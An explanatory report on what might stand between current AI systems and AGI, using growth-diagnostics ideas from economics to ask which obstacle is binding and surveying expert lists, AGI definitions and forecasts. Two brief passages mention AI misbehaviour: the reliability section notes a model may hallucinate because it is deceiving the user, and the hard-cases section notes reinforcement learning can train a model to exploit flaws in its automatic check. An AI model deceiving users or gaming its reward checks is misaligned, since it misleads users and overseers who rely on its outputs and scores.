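# Obstacles to artificial general intelligence and the signs that each one is binding

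## What AGI means here and how current AI systems are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Cognitive work is roughly whatever a person can do at a desk with a computer, such as keeping accounts, writing software, planning an experiment or running a project for six months. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build such a system. Researchers disagree about what still stands in the way. Some expect a shortage of training data, computer chips or electricity. Others think today's systems lack some ability that more data and chips will not supply. A few suspect that the models are already good enough and that the software around them is poor. In this report, an "obstacle" is anything that might stand between current systems and AGI.

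### The definition and its rivals

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses nearly the same definition. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from October 2025, uses AGI as shorthand for systems that could automate most cognitive labour. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI differently in its 2018 charter, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Taken literally, that includes physical work such as plumbing as well as cognitive labour.

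*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects eight such definitions, some far more demanding than others. One requires machines that do most professions as well as a typical worker, while a stricter one requires machines that match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI against a well-educated adult across ten areas such as reasoning and memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory among the serious deficits.

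People use the term "AGI" loosely. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man named a definition or a test, and researchers have no generally accepted test. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) suggests that such statements can refer to a machine that does well-defined tasks under human supervision, one that an employer could trust to work alone, or one that surpasses everybody. Brockman probably meant the first. Most cognitive work includes long stretches without a supervisor, so a machine that needs constant watching would not meet the definition above.

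If generality is the only test for AGI, no obstacles remain. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived with the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Those models were barely articulate, but users could ask them almost anything, which made them general in a way that a pocket calculator, though superhuman at arithmetic, is not. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first. For him, the goal includes sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given number of examples.

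Physical work is the clearest example of how a broader definition of AGI adds obstacles. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, together with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk took this as the arrival of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, objected. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his remarks that AI still has not mastered fully autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do. If AGI must do physical work, these shortcomings are obstacles to it. If AGI means only cognitive work, they matter only if they come from a weakness that also impairs cognitive work, such as a poor grasp of what will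 follow from an action, and LeCun thinks they do.

If AGI is defined by its effect on the economy, whether a system qualifies depends partly on how quickly people adopt it. "Transformative AI", one of the definitions Sarma and colleagues list, requires a change as large as the industrial revolution. A machine might do everything asked of an office worker and still fail that test for twenty years because firms, courts and hospitals had not adopted it. Forecasts also depend on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment, but they also attribute the gap to the wording of the survey's questions, so it is a poor measure of how long adoption would take.

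### How developers make a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It repeatedly measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights.

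The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather and clean an enormous collection of text, images and sound, and the model learns to predict it. For text, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but little skill at following instructions.

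Developers then refine the model. They may train it further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images for a model that will assist radiologists. Reinforcement learning matters more to the argument over obstacles. In this method, the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts the model's weights towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from people's preferences among answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is right. Automatic checks need few resources and can run millions of times, so reinforcement learning works far better for tasks that allow them, called verifiable tasks, than for tasks such as choosing a business strategy.

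Developers are willing to pay for ever larger training runs largely because of scaling laws. A scaling law is an observed pattern in which a model's performance tends to improve by a predictable amount when the developer multiplies the training compute (the amount of calculation) by ten. The pattern has held from small research models to the largest commercial ones, but it could fail at greater scale. It also predicts only technical scores, which may rise without the model becoming much more useful.

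### How a model works after release

Once a company releases a model, the weights stay fixed while people use it. If a law firm uses one version for a year, the weights will be the same at the end as on the first day, however many mistakes the lawyers corrected. The developer can fine-tune a new version or connect the model to a database of recent facts, but the model does not improve through use. It lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment without the loss of earlier skills. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without this ability.

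A model can adapt within a task, though. Everything it takes into account at one moment (the user's instructions, the documents, its own earlier output) is in its context window, which has a limited size. The lawyers can put the firm's style guide in the window, and the model will follow it until the guide drops out.

The amount of compute per answer can also vary. Developers have trained recent models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A system that answered at once chose a sugar cube, and explained away the colour by putting the cube in coffee. A system with a chain of thought tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the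 clues and chose the coffee bean. Earlier progress came mostly from larger models and more data, but by the end of 2025 a growing share came from extra compute at the time of use and from training after pretraining. The developer pays for pretraining once per model, but pays for a long chain of thought with every question.

Scaffolding, which many engineers call a harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. In an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with little supervision, the scaffolding runs a loop. The model outputs a proposed step, such as a web search. The software carries it out and puts the result into the context window, and the model then outputs the next step. The software can also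 save notes in a file and load them a week later, which gives a model with fixed weights something like a memory.

### Three families of obstacle

Some proposed obstacles are limits on inputs: the data, chips and electricity used to train and run a model, and the money to buy them. If one of these is the obstacle, researchers know what to do next but lack the means to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of compute for a leading training run at about $500 million and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Money can run short while the scaling law still holds. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the law.

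Other proposed obstacles are missing abilities, usually lasting learning, reliability and generalisation (good performance on problems unlike those in training). *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), the full study behind AISI's summary, listed insufficient reliability and adaptability and a low capacity for original insight among the gaps as of September 2025. A laboratory might have all the chips it wanted and still not know how to close such a gap. But the same study found that more compute had driven much of the progress on these gaps, so what looks like a missing ability may be a shortage of inputs.

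The remaining family of obstacles is limits on use. Poor scaffolding may hide ability that a model already has, and slow adoption may keep a capable system out of ordinary offices.

These families overlap, because the same failure can belong to a different family depending on how an engineer proposes to fix it. For example, if an assistant forgets a client's preferences from one week to the next, engineers could give it a longer context window, which requires more compute; let its weights change with experience, which requires a better training method; or write software that saves notes.

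Adoption should be treated separately because it can come after AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began using electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but opening an account takes much less work than reorganising a hospital around a new tool. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and staff training.

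Slow adoption is not an obstacle to building AGI, because a system that can do most cognitive work is AGI even if no hospital has licensed it. Slow adoption can delay AGI indirectly, since investors may stop paying for larger training runs if customers buy too little, but the obstacle is then a shortage of money, which is an input. Scaffolding stays on the list because a model and its software together might meet the definition when the model alone would not.

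### More of the same, or new ideas

Researchers divide most sharply over whether scaling up present methods will be enough for AGI or whether it needs new ideas, a question that Sarma and colleagues call arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Those who expect scaling to be enough point out that scaling laws have held so far and that a wide range of abilities has come with scale. LeCun is among the best-known opponents. The Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports his estimate that a typical large language model trains on about 60 terabytes of text, while a four-year-old has already taken in nearly 100 terabytes through the eyes. He concludes that an understanding of the physical world has to come from observing it and acting in it, and that more text may not supply it. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence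 surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI, as Voss (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. That figure is old by the standards of the field, but the Russian article *Что будет после AGI* (2026), on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, reports that scientists still differ over whether existing designs can overcome their weaknesses in continual learning and in modelling the world. The question is hard to settle partly because "present methods" keeps expanding to include new techniques. For example, someone who predicted in 2022 that AGI would need new ideas could fairly count reinforcement learning on long chains of thought as one of them, even though believers in scaling can now treat it as a present method to scale.

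## What it means for an obstacle to be binding

People who argue about scaling use the word "obstacle" for claims of very different strength. One researcher who calls the lack of continual learning in today's models an obstacle may mean that no amount of data and chips will produce AGI until somebody has a new idea about learning from experience. Another may mean only that it will delay AGI by some years. An engineer may expect no delay but high costs, because companies will have to retrain a separate copy of the model for every big customer. And some people suspect that a large laboratory could solve the problem fairly quickly with fifty good researchers, but that none has yet made it a priority.

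Only the claim that AGI needs a new idea gives a reason to expect progress to stop short of AGI, and a weaker claim is easily mistaken for it. Some of the experts AISI interviewed said that AGI would be impossible without continual learning, which is an ability. Someone can agree with them and still expect present methods, with more compute, to supply that ability.

The claim about priorities is probably the hardest to check, since an unsolved problem looks much the same from outside whether it is difficult or neglected. Economists at Harvard's Growth Lab face a similar puzzle when they find the main constraint on a poor country's growth and ask why nobody has removed it. In AI, neglect becomes a less believable explanation as the reward for solving a problem gets larger and more obvious. A model that learned a customer's business over time would be worth a great deal, so a laboratory would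 need some reason to ignore that problem for years, such as easier gains elsewhere.

### The definition

An obstacle is binding when easing it would speed progress towards AGI markedly and easing the others would not.

The term "binding" comes from economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) used it in *Growth Diagnostics* to help the governments of developing countries choose among reforms. Advisers had been giving these governments long lists of desirable changes, but with limited staff and political support, they could make only a few. The three economists assign each distortion in an economy, such as a badly designed tax or a restriction on borrowing, a number λ (lambda), which is the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion a little. The full gain also includes knock-on effects wherever else the economy is distorted. These effects can be good or bad, and the economists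 consider them nearly impossible to predict. They therefore recommend starting where λ seems largest, in the hope that a big direct gain will outweigh any harmful knock-on effects.

Some λ is always the largest, even if all of them are tiny. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, therefore write of the "most binding constraint", the distortion whose removal would yield the most growth. They add that nobody can identify it by studying one input in isolation. The definition above is stricter because it requires a marked gain from easing one obstacle and little from easing the rest, so there may be no binding obstacle.

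The comparison also has to hold spending equal, by asking what the same billion dollars would achieve if a laboratory spent it on chips, data or research into new training methods. Doubling the laboratory's chips will almost certainly do more than hiring one extra researcher, but mostly because it costs far more.

An input can be necessary without being binding. No laboratory can train a model without electricity, but a laboratory with power to spare gains nothing from another power station. Likewise, someone can believe that AGI needs a new idea and that chips are binding today, because present methods can still improve before the lack of that idea matters.

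### Inputs that can replace one another, and inputs that cannot

Suppose that progress depends on chips and on training methods, and that a laboratory has 2 units of chips and 6 units of methods. If each input can fully replace the other, progress is their sum:

2 + 6 = 8

Chips are the scarcer input, but they are not binding, because two more units of either chips or methods would raise the total to 10.

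Now suppose that neither input can replace the other, so that progress is whichever is smaller:

min(2, 6) = 2

Adding two units of chips raises progress from 2 to 4, while adding two units of methods leaves it at 2. Chips are therefore binding here, and they remain so until the laboratory has 6 units. After that, more chips don't increase progress unless methods improve too.

Most real inputs fall somewhere between these extremes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for the sum and zero for the minimum. A product of inputs lies in between. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a product to estimate the growth of "effective compute", the amount of calculation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. The paper estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much calculation, investment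 in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying the three factors gives about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year. On these figures, a shortage of money for chips would slow progress without stopping it, because better algorithms have the same effect as more chips.

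I would not rely on the exact numbers, and neither do Genewein and colleagues, who note that other estimates put the gain from algorithms alone closer to sixfold. Effective compute is an input, and they also leave open whether ability rises in proportion to it or much more slowly.

Some inputs have no replacement. If a hospital's nurses know that one ward floods in winter, but nobody has written it down, no number of chips will teach a model that fact. Human labour can become irreplaceable in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues point out that tasks that still require people would become economic bottlenecks as AI takes over the rest. If a research project has ten steps that each take a person one day, and an AI system does nine of them in minutes, the project still takes about a day. Making the system a thousand times faster at those nine steps would save almost no time, but automating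 the tenth would save nearly the whole day.

How far one input can replace another also depends on the time available. If a laboratory loses a shipment of chips, its researchers cannot make up for the loss within days, but over three years they may find an algorithm that makes the lost chips unnecessary.

### Four tests from development economics

Nobody can observe λ directly, so economists look for signs of it. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to make a diagnosis, and practitioners use four tests based on it. If an input is binding, its price should be high, growth should respond strongly when the input becomes easier to get, people should be trying to get around the shortage, and the businesses that need the least of the input should be doing best.

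These tests apply to AI only by analogy. A country has market prices, decades of statistics and neighbours to compare it with, while AI has a handful of secretive laboratories and no agreed unit of progress. Still, each test has a rough counterpart in AI.

Brazil and El Salvador show how the price test works. Around 2000, both countries grew slowly, saved little and had poorly schooled workforces, so an adviser working from a checklist would have given them the same advice. But in 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was over 30% after inflation, and the country was still borrowing heavily abroad, while Salvadoran banks charged some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America and had more money than local borrowers wanted. The 2005 paper concludes that a lack of savings was holding back Brazil, and that El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in. A small stock of something is therefore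 weak evidence that it is binding, because there may be little demand for it. In AI, the equivalent price is what laboratories will pay for more of an input, such as specialist training data. The test works poorly for missing abilities such as continual learning, which nobody sells.

El Salvador also illustrates the test of easing. If savings had been binding, the growing flow of money that emigrants sent home should have produced an investment boom. Instead, other domestic savings fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. Santos and Hani give a similar case in education. Ghana greatly expanded its schooling after 1970 while its income per head stagnated, so schooling was probably not what held it back. Thailand's schooling improved more slowly while its incomes rose rapidly, but Japanese manufacturers were building factories there during the same years, so the growth can't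 safely be credited to schooling.

A laboratory could apply the same test by making a model's context window ten times longer, changing nothing else, and counting how many more week-long projects the model completes. Economists cannot run such a test, because they cannot rerun Thailand's history without the Japanese factories. But outsiders seldom see these experiments. They see one commercial model replace another, usually with more compute, different data and new training methods all at once, so, like the economists, they cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

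Weak public institutions were a constraint in the Dominican Republic, but some industries found ways around them. Tourist resorts hired their own guards and built their own infrastructure, and factories that assembled goods for export operated under special rules. Income from tourism rose from $0.7 billion in 1991 to $2.5 billion in 2000. Similarly, AI engineers write scaffolding that saves notes to make up for a model's poor memory. Such efforts are good evidence that the people doing the work feel a lack, but weaker evidence that the lack is binding, because an easy workaround that works well removes most of the reason to fix the original problem.

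The last test is called "camels and hippos". A traveller who sees many camels and no hippos can guess that water is scarce, because hippos need far more of it than camels do. Similarly, if AI is short of automatic ways to check results, models should be further ahead in code and mathematics than in business strategy. But such a gap could also have other explanations. For example, developers write code all day and may have worked harder on the tasks they understand.

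Critics of the method object mostly to how it handles several causes at once. Hausmann and colleagues arrange their questions as a decision tree. An economist first asks whether investment is low because returns are poor or because finance is expensive, then discards one branch and moves down the other. Dixit (2006), in *Evaluating recipes for development success*, builds on their work but drops the tree, arguing that policymakers have to deal with many factors at once. The objection is even stronger for AI, where a single failure, such as poor memory, can belong to several branches.

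The tests also describe only the present. High prices show what is scarce now, but they may be a poor guide to what will be scarce after the shortage ends. This seriously limits the tests' use for identifying what stands between current systems and AGI, because the last obstacle may not show any signs yet.

### What makes a sign informative

The journal version of Dixit's paper, *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success* (2007), suggests a Bayesian procedure in place of the tree. An economist lists the possible causes of a country's trouble, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. The same arithmetic shows which signs are worth watching for in AI.

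A sign is more informative the more its probability depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that a laboratory has overcome the problem of learning on the job. The laboratory places one copy of its model in an accounting firm for three months, then compares it with a fresh copy that has access to the same files. The experienced copy makes far fewer mistakes. Say this result has a 70% chance of occurring if the obstacle has been overcome and a 10% chance if it has not.

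It helps to imagine 1,000 such situations. In 300 of them the laboratory has overcome the obstacle, and 70% of these, or 210, produce the sign. In the other 700 it has not, and 10% of these, or 70, produce the sign anyway. So the sign appears 280 times, and in 210 of those the obstacle has gone:

210 / (210 + 70) = 75%

Now suppose that the only news is a press release in which the laboratory announces that its model "learns from experience". Laboratories like to announce things. Say that the probability of the announcement is 90% if the obstacle has been overcome and 60% if it has not. Of the same 1,000 situations, 270 of the 300 produce the announcement, and so do 420 of the 700:

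270 / (270 + 420) = 39%

The announcement raises the estimate only from 30% to 39%, even though it was more likely than the accounting result to accompany success. The size of the increase depends on how many times more likely the evidence is with success than without it. That ratio is 1.5 for the announcement and 7 for the accounting result.

A sign that is nearly worthless when it appears, such as an announcement from the laboratory, may be quite useful when it fails to appear. If the laboratory announces nothing, the estimated chance that it has solved the problem falls from 30% to about 10%, because a company that had solved it would almost certainly have said so. If the accounting trial shows no improvement, the estimate falls only to 12.5%, since a trial can fail for many reasons.

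Weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Three independent announcements, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the 30% to 59%, while three newspaper reports of the same announcement would raise it only to 39%. Much of the evidence about AI is closer to the newspaper reports, because many claims rely on the same few tests and a fault in one test affects every claim that relies on it.

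The percentages in these examples are invented, and in practice people would disagree about them. It still helps to write down estimates before the result comes in. Someone who has given a result a 10% probability if the obstacle remains will find it awkward to claim afterwards that they expected it all along.

Both examples are about whether a laboratory has overcome an obstacle, not whether the obstacle was binding. A laboratory might solve continual learning and find that its models are hardly more useful, because something else was holding them back. A sign can show that an obstacle is binding only if the sign is more likely when that obstacle is holding up progress than when a different one is.

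### Hard cases

The definition fails when two obstacles bind together. Suppose progress on long projects equals the lower of two scores, memory and reliability, and both are 2. Raising either score to 4 achieves nothing while the other is still 2. Neither obstacle is binding under the definition, and an experimenter who eased them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Yet raising both scores to 4 doubles progress. The definition therefore needs to cover groups of obstacles. A group is jointly binding when easing all of its obstacles together speeds progress markedly and easing only some of them does not. Testing for this takes much more work, because ten candidate obstacles form 45 pairs.

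Easing one obstacle while another remains can do harm. Hausmann and colleagues argue that Brazil had more good projects than money to fund them. Reforms to make business more attractive would have increased the demand for loans without increasing savings, so much of the effect would have been higher interest rates. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, if the automatic check that scores a model's attempts is badly written, more compute may mostly train the model to exploit flaws in the check.

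One obstacle can also hide behind another. If three irreplaceable inputs stand at 2, 3 and 10, raising the lowest to 10 lifts progress only from 2 to 3, because the second input then becomes the limit. An observer might decide that the first input had never mattered much, or be surprised by how little progress followed. The next obstacle may also take years to bind. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for about a decade by working around its weak institutions, until a banking crisis in 2002 ended the boom. Hausmann and colleagues read the crash as a sign that growth had made the weak institutions more costly, perhaps enough to make them the binding constraint.

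A map of which abilities depend on which others might give some warning of hidden obstacles. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone propose drawing one, with an arrow from each milestone in AI research to the milestones it makes possible. They look for the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, since reaching one of these should bring progress in many areas at once. Such a milestone is a good candidate for a binding obstacle, but it may not be binding if the abilities it supports all require something else that is also missing. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their first map had limited authority because they drew the arrows themselves.

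Finally, an obstacle can stop being binding when researchers change their method. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may get past a shortage of high-quality data fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves as they act in simulations and in the real world. If this works, the shortage of human writing will remain, but it will limit only developers who train on human writing alone.

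So an obstacle is binding relative to the best method available. Let a laboratory have 6 units of compute, 2 units of human text and 1 unit of useful self-generated data, and suppose it can train on either kind of data. Progress is the better of the two results:

max(min(6, 2), min(6, 1)) = 2

Human text is binding, so doubling it from 2 units to 4 doubles progress. If the laboratory then learns to produce 5 units of good self-generated data, progress rises to 5, and doubling the human text no longer helps. In this scheme, the claim that AGI needs a new idea means that every method now on the list would fall short of AGI, however much of each input a laboratory had. That is much harder to establish than a shortage, because it covers combinations of present methods that nobody has tried.

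## How researchers compile lists of obstacles

The question researchers ask affects which obstacles they list. An interviewer who asks engineers what their models cannot do will get a list of missing abilities. A forecaster who asks what has to happen before machines do most of the world's work will also list the need for chip factories and robots, and the risk of war.

### Interviews and a map of milestones

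Carla Zoe Cremer's *Deep Limitations?* (2021) draws on interviews with 25 experts. Fourteen worked in machine learning or a related part of computer science, and the others included psychologists, philosophers, mathematicians and a specialist in animal cognition. The interviewers asked what deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would never be able to do and what its biggest limitations were. They did not ask for the steps to human-level AI. Cremer and Whittlestone, who used the interviews for their map of milestones, argue that nobody is trained to answer that question. But machine learning researchers know the faults of the methods they use, and psychologists know which human abilities machines seem to lack.

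Cremer and Whittlestone turned each limitation into a milestone. For instance, the complaint that deep learning needs too many examples became "efficient learning". Their 34 milestones include common sense, causal reasoning and conscious perception, as well as grammar and reading comprehension, which chatbots now handle well. Because they kept each expert's own terms, some milestones may be different names for the same problem.

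The next step is to draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. One part of the map centres on flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can find, reuse and update. An arrow runs into it from compact representation, since a system cannot store everything it senses in full detail. Five arrows run from flexible memory to abilities that depend on it. A system has to retrieve what it stored before to revise an old interpretation when new information arrives. It also needs flexible memory to learn from data that keep changing, and to go on learning over time. When a reward comes long after the action that earned it, the system has to remember what it did. To draw an analogy, it has to compare the present case with an earlier one.

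Flexible memory has the most outgoing arrows in this part of the map, so a breakthrough in memory should be an early warning of progress in five other areas. Cremer and Whittlestone call such a warning sign a canary, after the birds that alerted miners to bad air.

Counting only direct arrows can understate how much depends on a milestone, though. Compact representation has only one outgoing arrow here, to flexible memory, but the five milestones that depend on memory also depend on representation. Counting everything downstream would give representation six milestones and memory five. On the full map, representation does qualify as a canary, because it also leads to grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation.

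Cremer and Whittlestone revised the method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021, reprinted 2024). A milestone with few outgoing arrows can now be a canary if it is the only way to reach something important. They suppose, for example, that a system must be able to account for things it cannot observe, such as another person's intentions, before it can reason about causes. If no other arrow leads to causal reasoning, the ability to account for unobserved things is a canary even if it has only one outgoing arrow. Such a milestone is closer to a binding obstacle, because nothing else can take its place.

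Every arrow on the map is Cremer and Whittlestone's own guess. They would like large and varied panels of experts to draw later maps, but they expect the panels to have trouble agreeing. Researchers may also overrate the importance of their own fields. Since a missed warning could do more harm than a false alarm, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest setting a low bar for what counts as a canary. But if the bar is too low, so many milestones will count as canaries that the map will no longer help researchers decide what to watch.

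### Interviews with people who expect scaling to work

AISI's 2025 study also began with interviews, but paid more attention to what progress would look like. Heitmann and colleagues spoke to experts inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop with the institute's research unit. They arrived at eight indicators of progress, and for each one they assessed the evidence so far and suggested what other evidence would be relevant.

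AISI's summary has six headings: tasks that are hard to verify, tasks that take people a long time, complex environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight. Some of its proposed signs would be more informative than others. For hard-to-verify tasks, one sign is an AI system winning an essay prize with human judges. That would be good evidence about essays but much weaker evidence about business strategy, where a decision may take years to succeed or fail and nobody can be sure which decision caused the result.

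For complex environments, AISI points to field trials. In one, Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine, which did not make a profit. In another, AI Village, teams of AI agents try to complete tasks such as raising money for a charity. Such trials are slow and hard to repeat, but a model cannot do well in them just because its developer trained it on similar test questions.

For long tasks, AISI relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, month-long tasks would be within reach by 2030. Sarma and colleagues note that the trend may have sped up since those measurements.

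The signs for reliability are harder to interpret. Several tests count hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. But AISI acknowledges that a model that could do better may still hallucinate because its training rewarded confident answers, or even because it is deceiving the user. A falling hallucination rate might therefore mean only that the developer changed what training rewards.

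The proposed sign for adaptability is a technique that lets a model adjust its own weights in response to new examples, especially once people use it outside lab demonstrations. The proposed signs for original insight are AI-written papers in leading journals, or a rising share of AI-generated hypotheses that hold up when tested. I think the hypotheses are the better sign, since journals also publish competent papers that contain no original ideas.

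The study's main weakness is its choice of experts. AISI wanted to know about obstacles in the relatively near future, so it mostly interviewed people who think that scaling up large language models will be enough for AGI. That aim is reasonable, but it limits the list, because these experts are unlikely to name an obstacle that scaling cannot overcome.

The choice of experts could affect which obstacles a list emphasises. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of researchers doubted that scaling would be enough. If AISI had picked twenty of the respondents at random, about fifteen would have held that view, and they might well have given more space to missing world models (internal representations that let a system predict what will happen around it). However, the survey is not a list of obstacles, and a respondent could doubt that scaling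 is enough without having any particular missing ability in mind.

### Working back from a definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human abilities. Its standard is a well-educated adult, whose abilities it divides into parts using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists derived this theory from over a century of test results through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The paper covers ten broad abilities, with tasks for each, and gives each ability 10 points out of 100. A model falls short of AGI wherever it loses many points.

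| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. The score for storing memories stayed at zero.

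The total can hide a gap like that. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score

9 × 10 + 0 = 90

Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves and warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia. Adding up the scores is a problem because a gain in one ability can make up for a loss in another. One speed test, worth a single point, involves drawing circles quickly with a mouse, and a point gained there offsets a point lost in memory.

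Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. By that comparison, a model's overall score should be its lowest score, not the sum of its scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, despite two years of progress between them. The sum shows that progress but hides the missing ability. The paper recommends publishing the ten scores alongside the total, which avoids both problems.

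A deeper weakness comes from basing the list on tests of people. Factor analysis finds the abilities in which people differ, so something nearly all adults did equally well would not show up as a separate ability, even if machines could not do it at all. Intelligence tests also tend to be short, which makes them poorly suited to measuring work on a project that takes a month. AISI's interviewees, who were thinking about jobs, listed long tasks and messy surroundings, neither of which is among the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts how much work AI will automate.

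The scores are also a reason to be careful with maps like Cremer and Whittlestone's, because the order in which humans develop abilities may be a poor guide to the order in which machines do. Children can remember what happened yesterday years before they learn algebra, but GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories.

A list of gaps does not show how hard each one is to close, so Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort the gaps into three grades of difficulty. Some need only "business-as-usual" research and engineering. Others need a "standard breakthrough", about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. The hardest would need a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the kind of network that underlies today's language models. They put no gaps in the hardest grade and only one, the storage of long-term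 memories, in the middle grade. They expect business-as-usual work to close the rest.

The reasons for these grades vary in quality. For visual reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott cite a trend. On part of a test called SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. For hearing, they suspect neglect because a small company, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the large laboratories, which is the kind of evidence that distinguishes a neglected problem from a hard one.

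Khoja and Hiscott have much less evidence on intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott rely on the general tendency of scores to rise together. The grade for memory is based partly on interviews in which heads of AI companies sounded confident. Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hendrycks contributed to the article, so the article is not an independent check on the framework.

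Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The threshold is well chosen because a model with full marks for everything else would still need more than half the points for storing memories.

### Multiplying conditions

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten events that would all have to happen for AGI to transform the economy by 2043. They estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened. The last column gives the running product of these estimates. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took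 to include physical work and large-scale deployment.

| Event by 2043 | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
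| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

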